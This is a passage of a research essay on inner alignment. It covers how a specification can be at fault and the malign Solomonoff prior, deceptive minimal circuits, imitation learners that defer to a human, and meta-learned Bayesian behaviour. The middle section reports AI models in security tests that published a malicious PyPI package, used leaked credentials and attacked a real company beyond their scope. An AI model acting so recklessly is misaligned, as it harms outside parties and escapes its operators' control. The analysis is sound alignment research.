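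Hubinger further divides failures of generalisation into those where an agent loses its competence, such as by bumping into walls in an unfamiliar maze, and those where it stays competent but has the wrong goal, such as by taking the shortest route to a red barrel. The second kind is more worrying because the agent will be good at reaching the wrong goal. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he said the main worry was that the implicit prior of a practical training method will probably favour hostile solutions.

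*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* mentions a simpler option: treating the whole problem as one of accuracy on new cases. It notes that a strong enough guarantee of accuracy would rule out systems that behave well in training and then competently pursue unwanted goals in use. This approach would also let researchers use existing learning theory without defining a learned optimiser, although a guarantee about average accuracy could miss a rare, well-timed error.

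### How exact a specification would have to be

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth that objective, data and prior should be considered together, but disagreed that this makes most of the inner problem disappear. Shimi wrote that it would disappear if designers could choose the three so that there was exactly one best solution, the search always reached it, and every other solution where the search might settle scored badly. But he expected a specification that precise to be "pretty much equivalent to specifying exactly the result we want", which people generally can't do.

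Counting the possibilities shows roughly how much precision is required. Suppose a situation has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the door is red and whether there is a barrel, and the system must answer yes or no in each situation. There are 2²⁰ situations, or about a million. If the training data cover half of them, the other 524,288 could each be answered either way, so 2^524,288 different rules fit the data perfectly. Only data on every situation would leave a single rule, and the designers would then have written out all the answers. A prior can choose among the rules instead, but the designers then need a reason to trust its choice in the half a million situations that the data don't cover.

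Shimi concluded that the inner problem comes from the limits on people's ability to say what they want. Real specifications leave several solutions tied, so even a perfect search has to return one that nobody chose over the others.

### What the classification changes

Counting the network's preference for colour as part of the specification would reduce the added risk in the maze example from 0.10 to zero by definition, but the trained agent would still get stuck in 10 of every 100 mazes. Wentworth doesn't count it, because he includes a prior in the specification only where there is one, and nobody wrote one for the maze network. But because inductive bias acts like a prior, it is easy to treat it as something the designers specified.

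*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes such disputes to people not having said which duties belong to the reward and which to the training process. A question-answering system rewarded for correct answers might kidnap people to make them ask it easy questions. A penalty for kidnapping would prevent this, which suggests an outer failure. But many people feel that rewarding correct answers is right for the task and that training should take care of the rest, which suggests an inner failure. The post recommends settling the division of duties first. One reply adds that a problem and its solution need not fall into the same category. People can guard against a system with bad goals by controlling what it can do, without correcting the goals.

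Others doubt that the division is useful. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that building an objective robust enough to grade any plan is unnecessary and extremely hard, and that getting a system to care about exactly that objective might be harder than the whole alignment problem.

Demski observed that everyone in his exchange with Wentworth agreed the problem with the prior needs solving and disagreed only about what to call it. The argument about names therefore can't show that lack of control is harmless. Even if Wentworth is entirely right, there is still imperfect search, which full control would remove.

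### Models that attacked real systems during a test

One case shows how hard the labels are to apply. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find secret information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic also set no limits on where they could look.

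In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly blamed the set-up. It described the three incidents then known as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had arguably reasonable grounds for thinking that everything they found was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* later also blamed the evaluation supply chain, because one outside partner had built all four tests. By then Anthropic had revised its view, having found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

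In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. The model had noted early on that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

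Anthropic showed the outputs from that session one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the session itself, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. This alone doesn't prove a bad disposition, because the separate copies hadn't seen the false instruction. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Anthropic replayed the session from just before the model committed to the upload, with the false instruction still in place but stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way. Telling the model explicitly that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by its original route, but in 22% of those replays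 the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

Anthropic also supplied the missing limits by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder. The missing instruction and the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing therefore both mattered a good deal.

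Better instructions were enough to stop Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had almost the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. In replays, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business was real made little difference (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. But the model was also at fault, because it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

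The case closest to a pure failure of set-up involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times and, between attempts, broke into a third party's machine.

The instructions were wrong because they included a false statement about the internet and left out limits. The model had learned to favour evidence for continuing and to press on despite possible harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that an accidental connection can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

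The disposition may have come from a faulty specification. Anthropic found flawed training tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts because its surroundings were simulated, as they were in those tasks. "This is simulated" was as reliable there as "doors are red" was in the mazes, so those tasks could not distinguish a model that checks whether its surroundings are simulated from one that assumes it. Anthropic had also left out some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because employees found the version trained without them more usable. It now calls that a mistake. A copy trained from a midway point with more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1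 for the released model. But the rate of biased reasoning hadn't risen during training, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

Under Wentworth's scheme, the flawed and missing tasks are bad training data, so the specification was at fault. Under Hubinger's, the model generalised badly from tasks in which its assumption happened to be true. Both descriptions fit the facts, but neither determines the added risk, which depends on what a fully controlled program would have done with the same specification. If the specification was only the prompt, that program would have accepted that there was no internet, treated PyPI as part of the exercise, and uploaded the package, so full control would have prevented none of the harm. If the specification also included Anthropic's general wish that its models not harm outsiders, and the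 program judged the evidence as well as the separate copies did, it would have stopped before the upload, and all the harm done through the package would count as added risk.

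## Whether an ideal learner under full control would be safe

Suppose the designers had full control and used it to install the best learning rule known in theory. If that rule were dangerous even when a machine carried it out perfectly, lack of control couldn't be the source of the danger. The same harm would appear in both R(no control, S) and R(full control, S), so it would cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Several alignment researchers think the most famous ideal rule is dangerous in this way.

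### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed the rule in 1964 as a method for predicting any sequence of symbols. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a computer can run. The learner keeps every program whose output matches the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This combines two old principles described in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011): Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and Ockham's razor favours the simplest. If your watch shows one o'clock, a friend may have put it forward three hours as a joke, but that theory takes longer to state than the theory that the watch is right, so it gets less weight.

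Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, write the prior probability of a string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. M(x) is also the probability that the computer prints x if its program comes from coin flips. To predict the next symbol, the learner divides M(x followed by that symbol) by M(x). People call M the universal prior. No computer can calculate it exactly, so real machines could only approximate it.

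The rule comes with a strong guarantee. Let μ be the process that really generates the data, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that describes it. If M_t and μ_t are the probabilities that the learner and the true process give to each possible symbol at step t, then

Σ_t E[Σ (M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The reason is easiest to see for a sequence with no randomness. The shortest program for that sequence alone contributes 2^(−K) to M, so M can't fall below 2^(−K) however long the sequence gets. But each time the learner gives the correct symbol a probability below 1, M shrinks by that factor. The shortfalls from 1 can therefore add up to at most K ln 2 over all time, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program.

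This limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Chernov and colleagues remark that the universality of M rules out "useful statements about the prediction quality at particular time instances". But they prove a sharper bound on future errors, which depends mainly on how much information about μ is still missing from the data. If the sequence is one random 512-by-512 colour picture repeated forever, the older bound allows more than six million errors, and theirs allows only a handful. So the remaining error usually shrinks as informative data come in. But data can't help the learner choose between two programs while both make the same predictions.

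### Ten bits

Suppose two programs have predicted a camera's output perfectly for a year. One is 1,010 bits long and will keep predicting correctly. The other is malign and only 1,000 bits long. It will match the camera until the operators use its prediction for an important decision, and then it will predict something false.

Both programs fit the data equally well, so their relative weights depend only on the prior, as with "door" and "red". The prior gives the malign program 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the other. On the important day, the learner therefore gives the false prediction a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. Once the learner sees the true outcome, the malign program's weight drops to zero and the learner predicts perfectly from then on. With only these two programs, the guarantee limits total error to ln 1,025, about 6.9, and the learner's total error is about 1.

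Many malign programs could also share the 1,024 units of weight and err on different days. Each time the false predictions outweigh the true one, the learner makes a serious mistake and then discards more than half of its total weight. The total starts at 1,025 and can halve only ten times before it gets down to the true program's 1 unit, so the learner can make at most ten such mistakes. That is very few for a lifetime, but they could fall on the ten decisions that matter most.

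### Why the malign program might be shorter

The example simply assumes those ten bits, and at first sight they should go the other way. A malign program has to predict as well as an honest one and also decide when to lie. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, nevertheless argued in 2016 that malign hypotheses may make up a large part of the universal prior. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument in detail:

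1. Very short programs can generate whole universes. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells switches on and off by a few simple rules. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to output the state of some cell at intervals. He takes 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
2. The universal prior penalises length and ignores running time, so such a program can run for as long as it takes intelligent life to evolve.
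3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that a program simulating them has a good deal of weight in the universal prior, and that they can affect its output by controlling the right cell.
4. Anyone elsewhere who makes decisions with the universal prior is open to their influence. The inhabitants work out who might do so, output accurate predictions of those people's data, and switch to false ones when there is something to gain.

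An honest program has to specify our universe and then pick out one camera from everything in it, which may take a lot of bits. The malign program doesn't need to contain that information, because the inhabitants compute it and running time doesn't count against a program. It also doesn't contain an instruction to lie, because the inhabitants arrive at that plan on their own. Xu uses this point to answer the objection that malign programs must be longer.

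The inhabitants also save bits by being selective. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other universes and decisions, they can give 10^9 to 10^12 times as much weight to the cases they care about, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. These estimates are very uncertain, but a gap of ten bits looks small compared with an advantage of that size.

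### Objections to the argument

One difficulty is that the inhabitants can't see their program's output, so they have to guess which cell it is read from. The simplest instruction would be to read a cell from the beginning of time, long before anybody existed to control it. Christiano answers that the honest program has a similar problem, since it must start recording at a particular place and date. The inhabitants can also send their message through many cells at once, but each wrong guess still reduces their weight. The argument depends on which program needs more bits for its output instruction, and nobody has counted the bits for either program.

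Simulating other civilisations would also take a lot of computing power, which the inhabitants might prefer to use at home. And if civilisations in many universes try to push the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that few universes will be both simple enough and home to civilisations interested in that decision, and that a hundred equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1%.

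In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024), one contributor pointed out that the argument only works if using the prior takes more computing power than understanding it well enough to control it. If the inhabitants need as much computation as the learner that simulates them, they can't outwit it. Another contributor replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency, but agreed that a malign hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the learner does.

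Xu thought the problem might not matter in practice because the universal prior is so hard to compute. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, disagreed in a review of Xu's post. In her story, wizards summon a superhuman being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not someone else, and works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate precisely its point of view. It concludes that these simulators are its real summoners and starts serving them. Kosoy thinks any powerful learner is vulnerable to this if it favours simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and reasons well enough to guess what other universes contain. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction. When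 a commenter on Kosoy's review doubted that any such reasoning could persuade a person to stab their own family, Kosoy answered that people do strange things because they believe in heaven and hell.

A more basic objection is that if sound reasoning leads a learner to conclude that it is probably in a simulation, then the conclusion is correct and not the result of an attack. Cole Wyeth used to hold this view. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly gives it up, though he still has reservations. His reason is that Solomonoff induction ignores the fact that the learner is part of the world it is predicting, so its conclusions about its own situation may not be sound. One comment on Wyeth's post describes a computable version of Solomonoff induction that limits both the length and the running time of programs. Compared with any efficient predictor within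 those limits, it makes at most about *n* more mistakes, where *n* is the predictor's length in bits. Like the earlier guarantee, this one limits the number of extra mistakes but not when they happen.

The argument describes a believable way for an ideal predictor to go wrong, but nobody has shown that malign programs would outweigh honest ones. If malign programs do outweigh them, full control over the learner won't protect designers who install the universal prior. Wentworth would say that those designers specified the wrong prior.

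### A rocket design from a simulated adviser

It is strange that a learner with unlimited computing power could be outwitted by something it is computing. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor (2017) built a small model to find out what has to go wrong for this to happen. "Daemon" is an older word for an unwanted agent inside a learner or a program. In the model, an agent, here called the asker, wants a rocket that reaches Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien adviser and use the adviser's design.

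1. Every design is a string of bits. A design works only if its hash starts with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles a string into a code that is quick to compute but extremely hard to work backwards from.
2. The first bit of the design shows whether the rocket is treacherous, meaning that it will serve the adviser's goals. The adviser wants a treacherous rocket. The asker would rather have a loyal one, but cares more about having one that works. Say it values success at 1 and treachery at −0.5.
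3. The adviser knows two working designs, one loyal and one treacherous. The asker knows neither.
4. The asker simulates the adviser, which offers the treacherous design.
5. The asker checks the hash and finds that the design works. Building it is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and having no rocket is worth 0, so it builds it.

The adviser hasn't lied, and the asker can see from the first bit that the rocket is treacherous. The asker accepts it anyway because finding another working design would take about 2^100 attempts, or some 40 billion years at a trillion per second. The adviser's power comes entirely from knowing one logical fact that the asker doesn't. If the asker knew the loyal design, it would ignore the adviser and get the full value of 1.

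Taylor finds this situation peculiar for an ideal agent. The asker is running the adviser, so the asker's own computation already contains the loyal design somewhere. An ideal agent would learn from everything it computes, including the thoughts of the agents it simulates, so the adviser would have nothing to bargain with. Taylor concludes that simulated agents shouldn't be a problem for ideal agents. The main exception would be if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to discover certain facts, and the ideal agent couldn't take those facts directly from the simulation.

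By this standard, Solomonoff induction is immensely powerful but not ideal. It judges each program by its output and ignores what the program's inhabitants worked out along the way. Taylor notes a similar flaw in logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simple traders. Some traders have information before the market's prices reflect it, and the algorithm can get that information only through their bets. A commenter suspected that extracting it directly is possible but would make the algorithm much slower. Designers with full control could still be stuck, because nobody has written down the rule that Taylor's conclusion calls for.

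### Whether small circuits are safe

Limited computing power might even make a learner safer. The civilisations in the universal prior depend on running time not being penalised, so a learner that penalised computation would leave them less of it for planning. Christiano framed this as the question of whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a harmful agent. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that turns inputs into outputs.

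He suspected that the smallest circuit for a prediction task would not contain an agent that decides whether to predict well. If a circuit did contain such an agent, and the agent decided to predict well for now, somebody could replace that reasoning with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and would always try to predict well, so the original wasn't the smallest. Turning this into a proof is hard, because the agent's workings might be so scrambled across the circuit that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove.

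*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the circuit is itself a learner. Take a large set of tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples". A circuit could store the answers for a few of them, but with enough tasks, searching for a good model and then running it should take fewer gates. If this search finds a deceptive model for one of the tasks, then the smallest circuit for all the tasks combined will behave deceptively on that one, because it contains the search. The pressure to be small applies to the circuit but not to the models its search finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

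A commenter noticed that the formal proof would work for any property that one task's solution might have, not just deception, so the conclusion depends on Hubinger's assumptions. Another doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all. People use machine learning because they can't write the direct program, but the smallest circuit is the best one that exists, even if no one could find it. Hubinger replied that for the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, it is hard to imagine a table of stored answers beating gradient descent. That makes search plausible for some tasks, but it doesn't show that the search would produce something deceptive.

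Other proposed counterexamples don't need a search over models. To predict an opponent's moves in a game, a circuit may have to contain a model of the opponent. If the opponent knows that later games will be different, it can play the training games in a way that sets a trap for whoever relies on the circuit. Another example is the smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as early humans did. Working out every action from the goal of having descendants takes a lot of computation, so the circuit might pursue tasty food and friends instead, and would keep doing so in a world where these no longer led to more descendants. This circuit has no room for plotting, but it still ends up with the wrong goal, for much the same reason as the agent that heads for red things. Limiting computation may therefore make plotting less likely but this kind of wrong goal more likely.

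### Asking when plausible models disagree

Designers might not need to keep malign hypotheses out of a learner if they can stop those hypotheses from acting alone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and sometimes hands the choice of action back to them. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights of its models of the demonstrator, using only actions that the demonstrator really chose.
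2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

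If one model gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the learner uses the lower probability for each action. It goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. If one model gives "left" a probability of 1 and the other gives "right" a probability of 1, both minimums are zero and the learner always asks.

If the malign model is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, the honest model has about 1/1,025 of the weight, so a learner with α = 0.00001 keeps both. The two models disagree on the important day, so the learner queries the demonstrator, whose answer eliminates the malign model. With α = 0.01, the learner would have dropped the honest model and acted on the malign one.

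Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model starts with weight w, it stays among the models that the learner keeps, at every step for ever, with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the example that is about 99%. They also limit how often the learner asks. If q_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ q_t³] ≤ |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

so questions become rarer over time. And as long as the true model is kept, any event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, however bad the event might be. Solomonoff's guarantee has nothing like this. The protection is weak in numerical terms, though, because the imitator's probability of disaster may fall much more slowly than the demonstrator's.

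They tested the learner on an invented travel agency, where it imitates an employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the employee's habits, and α was 10^(−14). It asked about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. If all the models started with equal weight, the formula above would give a limit of about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem doesn't explain why the learner asked so seldom.

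### The price of asking

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post that presented the paper, Christiano explained why the learner has to ask so many questions in the worst case. Suppose there are N models, only one of them true, and N risky decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad models make the same catastrophic prediction and only the true model predicts something else. On each of the other decisions, a single bad model's prediction differs from the rest, which are right. The learner sees one model against all the others every time, so it has to ask about practically every decision. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w might be below 2^(−10^14) for a realistic model of a human being.

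Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail almost immediately and that a few questions would eliminate vast numbers of them. What counts is how much weight the treacherous models have, compared with the true one, after that. Kosoy sketched a cheaper scheme on this basis, for yes-or-no predictions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. Assume that the true model has weight at least δ and that all malign models together have weight at most ε. The learner answers when the models on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or when no remaining model disagrees, and otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly

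log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If malign models have 1,024 times the weight of the true one, a 10-bit advantage, the second term is about 1,000 questions, which a patient demonstrator could answer. With a 100-bit advantage, the ratio is 2^100, so the term is about 10^30 questions, more than anyone could answer.

Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether the honest model or a treacherous one is likely to be shorter. Cohen's best guess was the honest model, because a treacherous model has to work out both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a treacherous model could contain the honest one and still be shorter, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised by a difference of 100 bits. Each bit of difference doubles the ratio, so the scheme is practical only if the two kinds of model are almost exactly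 the same length.

The theorems also require the true demonstrator to be among the learner's models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings.

Hubinger first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by starting from a perfectly Bayesian learner. He withdrew this objection when another commenter pointed out that Bayesian updating represents the training process in the paper, and that the models it chooses among can still be treacherous. But he maintained that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. The method needs many models and a reliable record of their posterior weights, but gradient descent produces only one network. Designers could train several networks and compare them, but Hubinger expects networks trained in the same way to behave alike, so they might all make the same false prediction, with no disagreement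 to reveal it.

If he is right, control over the learner is valuable in this case. Designers with full control could install Cohen and colleagues' rule, and their system would ask for guidance on the important day, when a single trained network might act without asking. This doesn't refute premise 2, because the rule contains no description of good behaviour and so counts as a standard learning rule. But premise 3 is in doubt, because nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything close to this rule.

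### Regret and the natural prior

Kosoy thinks Hubinger draws too sharp a line between Bayesian learners and gradient descent. The earlier claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm does well on average over "some natural prior" is hers, and she means that the algorithm's Bayesian regret vanishes in the long run. If R(ν) is the average reward per step that a learner loses in world ν, compared with the best possible behaviour there, then Bayesian regret is

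Σ w(ν) R(ν)

where w(ν) is the prior weight of each world.

Regret is a better measure of safety than prediction error. A false prediction that leads to disaster counts as only one error, but regret includes the reward lost at every later step. Kosoy uses the word "trap" for a situation from which a learner can never recover. Falling into a trap keeps the average loss from approaching zero, so a learner whose Bayesian regret vanishes must avoid traps in nearly all the worlds to which its prior assigns significant probability.

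The real world may not be one of those. Since no term in the sum is negative, the regret in the true world μ can be as high as the Bayesian regret divided by w(μ). If the Bayesian regret is 0.001 per step, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, and the true world has a weight of 1/1,025, the limit is 1.025. The guarantee then allows the worst outcome at every step, again because of the ten missing bits.

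A learner also can't find the traps by trying everything. Kosoy proposes delegative reinforcement learning, in which the learner can hand any decision to a human. The human is assumed never to fall into a trap and to take the best action at least some of the time. As with the rule of Cohen and colleagues, safety depends on having a person to ask.

If deep learning has a natural prior, malign hypotheses may be a problem for trained networks too. According to Xu, Christiano makes roughly the same argument about the implicit prior of neural networks. The danger would then exist with or without control, and lacking control would add risk only if designers who had it would use it to install something safer. But that prior is still unknown, and Kosoy concedes that we also don't know how fast regret falls in deep reinforcement learning, so we can't use the theory to determine how closely a real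 network follows any ideal rule.

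## Whether systems that learn on their own follow the standard rules

Researchers can't yet determine from theory how closely a trained network follows an ideal learning rule, but for some simple tasks they can calculate the ideal behaviour exactly and compare the network's behaviour with it. Most of these comparisons involve learned learners, the networks that keep learning after training has fixed their weights. If premise 3 is true, such a network will come close to the best possible learning rule for the tasks it trained on.

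### Learning with frozen weights

A common test is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot-machine levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The player has a fixed number of pulls and wants as many wins as possible. If every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start, the Bayesian estimate for a lever is

(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

It begins at 1/2. Three wins raise it to 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5, and a loss then lowers it to 4/6.

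A network can do this without changing its weights. At each step it takes in the last pull and its result, combines them with its memory, and produces an updated memory and a next choice. The weights determine how the memory changes. If they make the network add one to the correct tally after each pull, the memory will hold the wins and losses so far, and other weights can turn those tallies into 4/6.

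Training favours such weights because they score better on average. Suppose a network has to forecast the results of a single lever whose win rate changes from one training episode to the next, and two thirds of the episodes that begin with three wins and one loss continue with a win. Any forecast other than two thirds at that point gets a worse average score, so training pushes the network towards two thirds even though nobody programmed a formula for it. The spread of win rates across the training episodes acts as the prior. Designers therefore choose the network's prior when they choose its training tasks, at least for situations that those tasks include.

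Choosing between two levers is harder, because the player also has to explore. An untried lever has an estimated chance of winning of only 1/2, but if many pulls remain, it may be worth trying in case it wins nine times out of ten. The Gittins index gives the best balance between exploring and pulling the lever with the highest estimate.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained small networks with memory on 20,000 bandit episodes of 100 pulls each, then froze the weights and tested the networks on new bandits. The best five of 100 training set-ups lost less reward on average than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known hand-written rules for such problems, but more than the Gittins index. When the researchers stopped giving the networks information about their rewards, performance fell to chance.

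The procedure inside the network can be very different from the rule used to train it. In one experiment with eleven levers, nine paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, and that amount showed which lever paid 5. The network learned to pull the last lever once and then go straight to the best one. In another experiment, win rates drifted during an episode, and the network adapted faster in episodes where they drifted faster. Premise 3 can therefore only mean that a learned learner approximates the best rule for its training tasks, not that it copies the rule its designers used in training.

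That can be a bad rule for other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of linked levers, whose win rates always added up to 1. With such a pair, three wins and a loss on the left lever reduce the estimate for the right lever to 2/6, even if nobody has pulled it. These networks did well with other linked levers but badly with independent ones, where the estimate for the untried lever should have stayed at 1/2. A handwritten Bayesian program with the same prior would make the same mistake. The harm comes from choosing too narrow a set of tasks, so it doesn't count as added risk.

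Wang and co-authors proposed in 2018 that the brain also works like this, with the dopamine system slowly training the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly by itself. They simulated a task in which monkeys chose between images to earn juice. Their network performed about as well as the monkeys and kept improving after they fixed its weights. They concluded that a memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a series of similar tasks are enough to produce a learned learner.

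### How close the match is

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested premise 3 more directly. They chose ten forecasting tasks and four bandit tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour, and trained ten networks on each. By the end of training, the networks' forecasts and rewards were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal ones. Networks with different random starting weights converged on the same behaviour, and in the examples shown they maintained it over episodes of 30 steps, though they had trained on episodes of only 20.

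Mikulik and colleagues also tried to translate each network's memory into the Bayesian program's tallies, and the tallies back into the memory. The first translation worked very well, but the second was less reliable. They suspect that the networks keep information they don't need. A program that only counts treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads the same, but the two sequences may leave a network's memory in different states. The evidence from the bandit tasks is weaker because the memories of untrained networks often matched the tallies about as well, and an untrained network can preserve its whole history by accident without using it.

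These results support premise 3 where its conditions hold, meaning that the network can represent the best rule and training finds it. *Meta-learned models of cognition* gives the same two conditions. Mikulik and colleagues point out that one or both may fail in more complex tasks, and that nobody knows much about the second-best solutions that training then produces. When they replaced the memory with a short window of recent observations, performance became much worse.

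A learner that perfectly matches Bayes-optimal behavior may still not do what designers want. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities. With one pull left, such an agent is indifferent between a lever that it knows wins half the time and a lever it has never seen. Most people prefer the known lever, and that kind of caution can be useful when mistakes are dangerous. The paper also describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to ambiguity and risk. Designers who want caution can therefore specify it, but a learner won't be cautious in this way just because it is Bayes-optimal.

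### Learning from a prompt

Researchers disagree about how best to describe in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their version averages the examples in a prompt and ignores their order. It trains on many prompts, each made from a randomly chosen task. They split its expected squared error into two parts:

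error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian prediction. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal learner, because a few examples don't fully determine the task. For the lever with three wins and one loss, the posterior variance is about 0.032. If a model outputs 0.70 instead of the ideal 4/6, the Bayes gap is about 0.001.

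The Bayes gap is the closest thing in this theory to added risk. Suppose error stands in for harm, and designers with full control would install the ideal Bayesian predictor for their training tasks. That would eliminate the Bayes gap and leave only the posterior variance. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap shrinks as the network gets larger and trains on more and longer prompts. They also prove that if the inputs in use differ from those in training, the gap grows by at most a penalty proportional to the distance between the two distributions. More control would therefore be most useful on unfamiliar inputs, though the theorem does not cover entirely new kinds of task.

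Others describe in-context learning as gradient descent. Wakayama and Suzuki cite work by von Oswald and co-authors and by Dai and co-authors, in which transformers carry out something like steps of gradient descent while processing a prompt. The two descriptions needn't conflict. Take the lever again, just before its first loss, when the estimate is 4/5. A gradient step on the squared error moves the estimate towards the latest result, which is 0 for a loss. With a step size of 1/6, the new estimate is

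4/5 + (1/6) × (0 − 4/5) = 4/6

which is exactly what the Bayesian formula gives. "Bayesian" describes the answer, while "gradient descent" describes one way of calculating it. A network could do both, or reach a good answer in some other way.

Real language models fit the Bayesian description less closely. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked several small open models to predict coin flips. All of them favoured heads before seeing any evidence. Showing them a series of flips moved their predictions towards the coin's true bias. Three flips reduced the error considerably, but even a hundred didn't eliminate it. Larger models in one family were no better at this than smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to bad priors rather than faulty updating.

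They also changed the coin halfway through a run of 100 flips, from 75% heads to 25%. A Bayesian who assumes that the coin never changes gives every flip equal weight and ends up estimating the chance of heads at about 0.5. The models adapted faster, as if each flip counted a little less than the one after it. If each flip counts 0.9 times as much as the next, for example, the first fifty flips have almost no influence by the end and the estimate is about 0.25.

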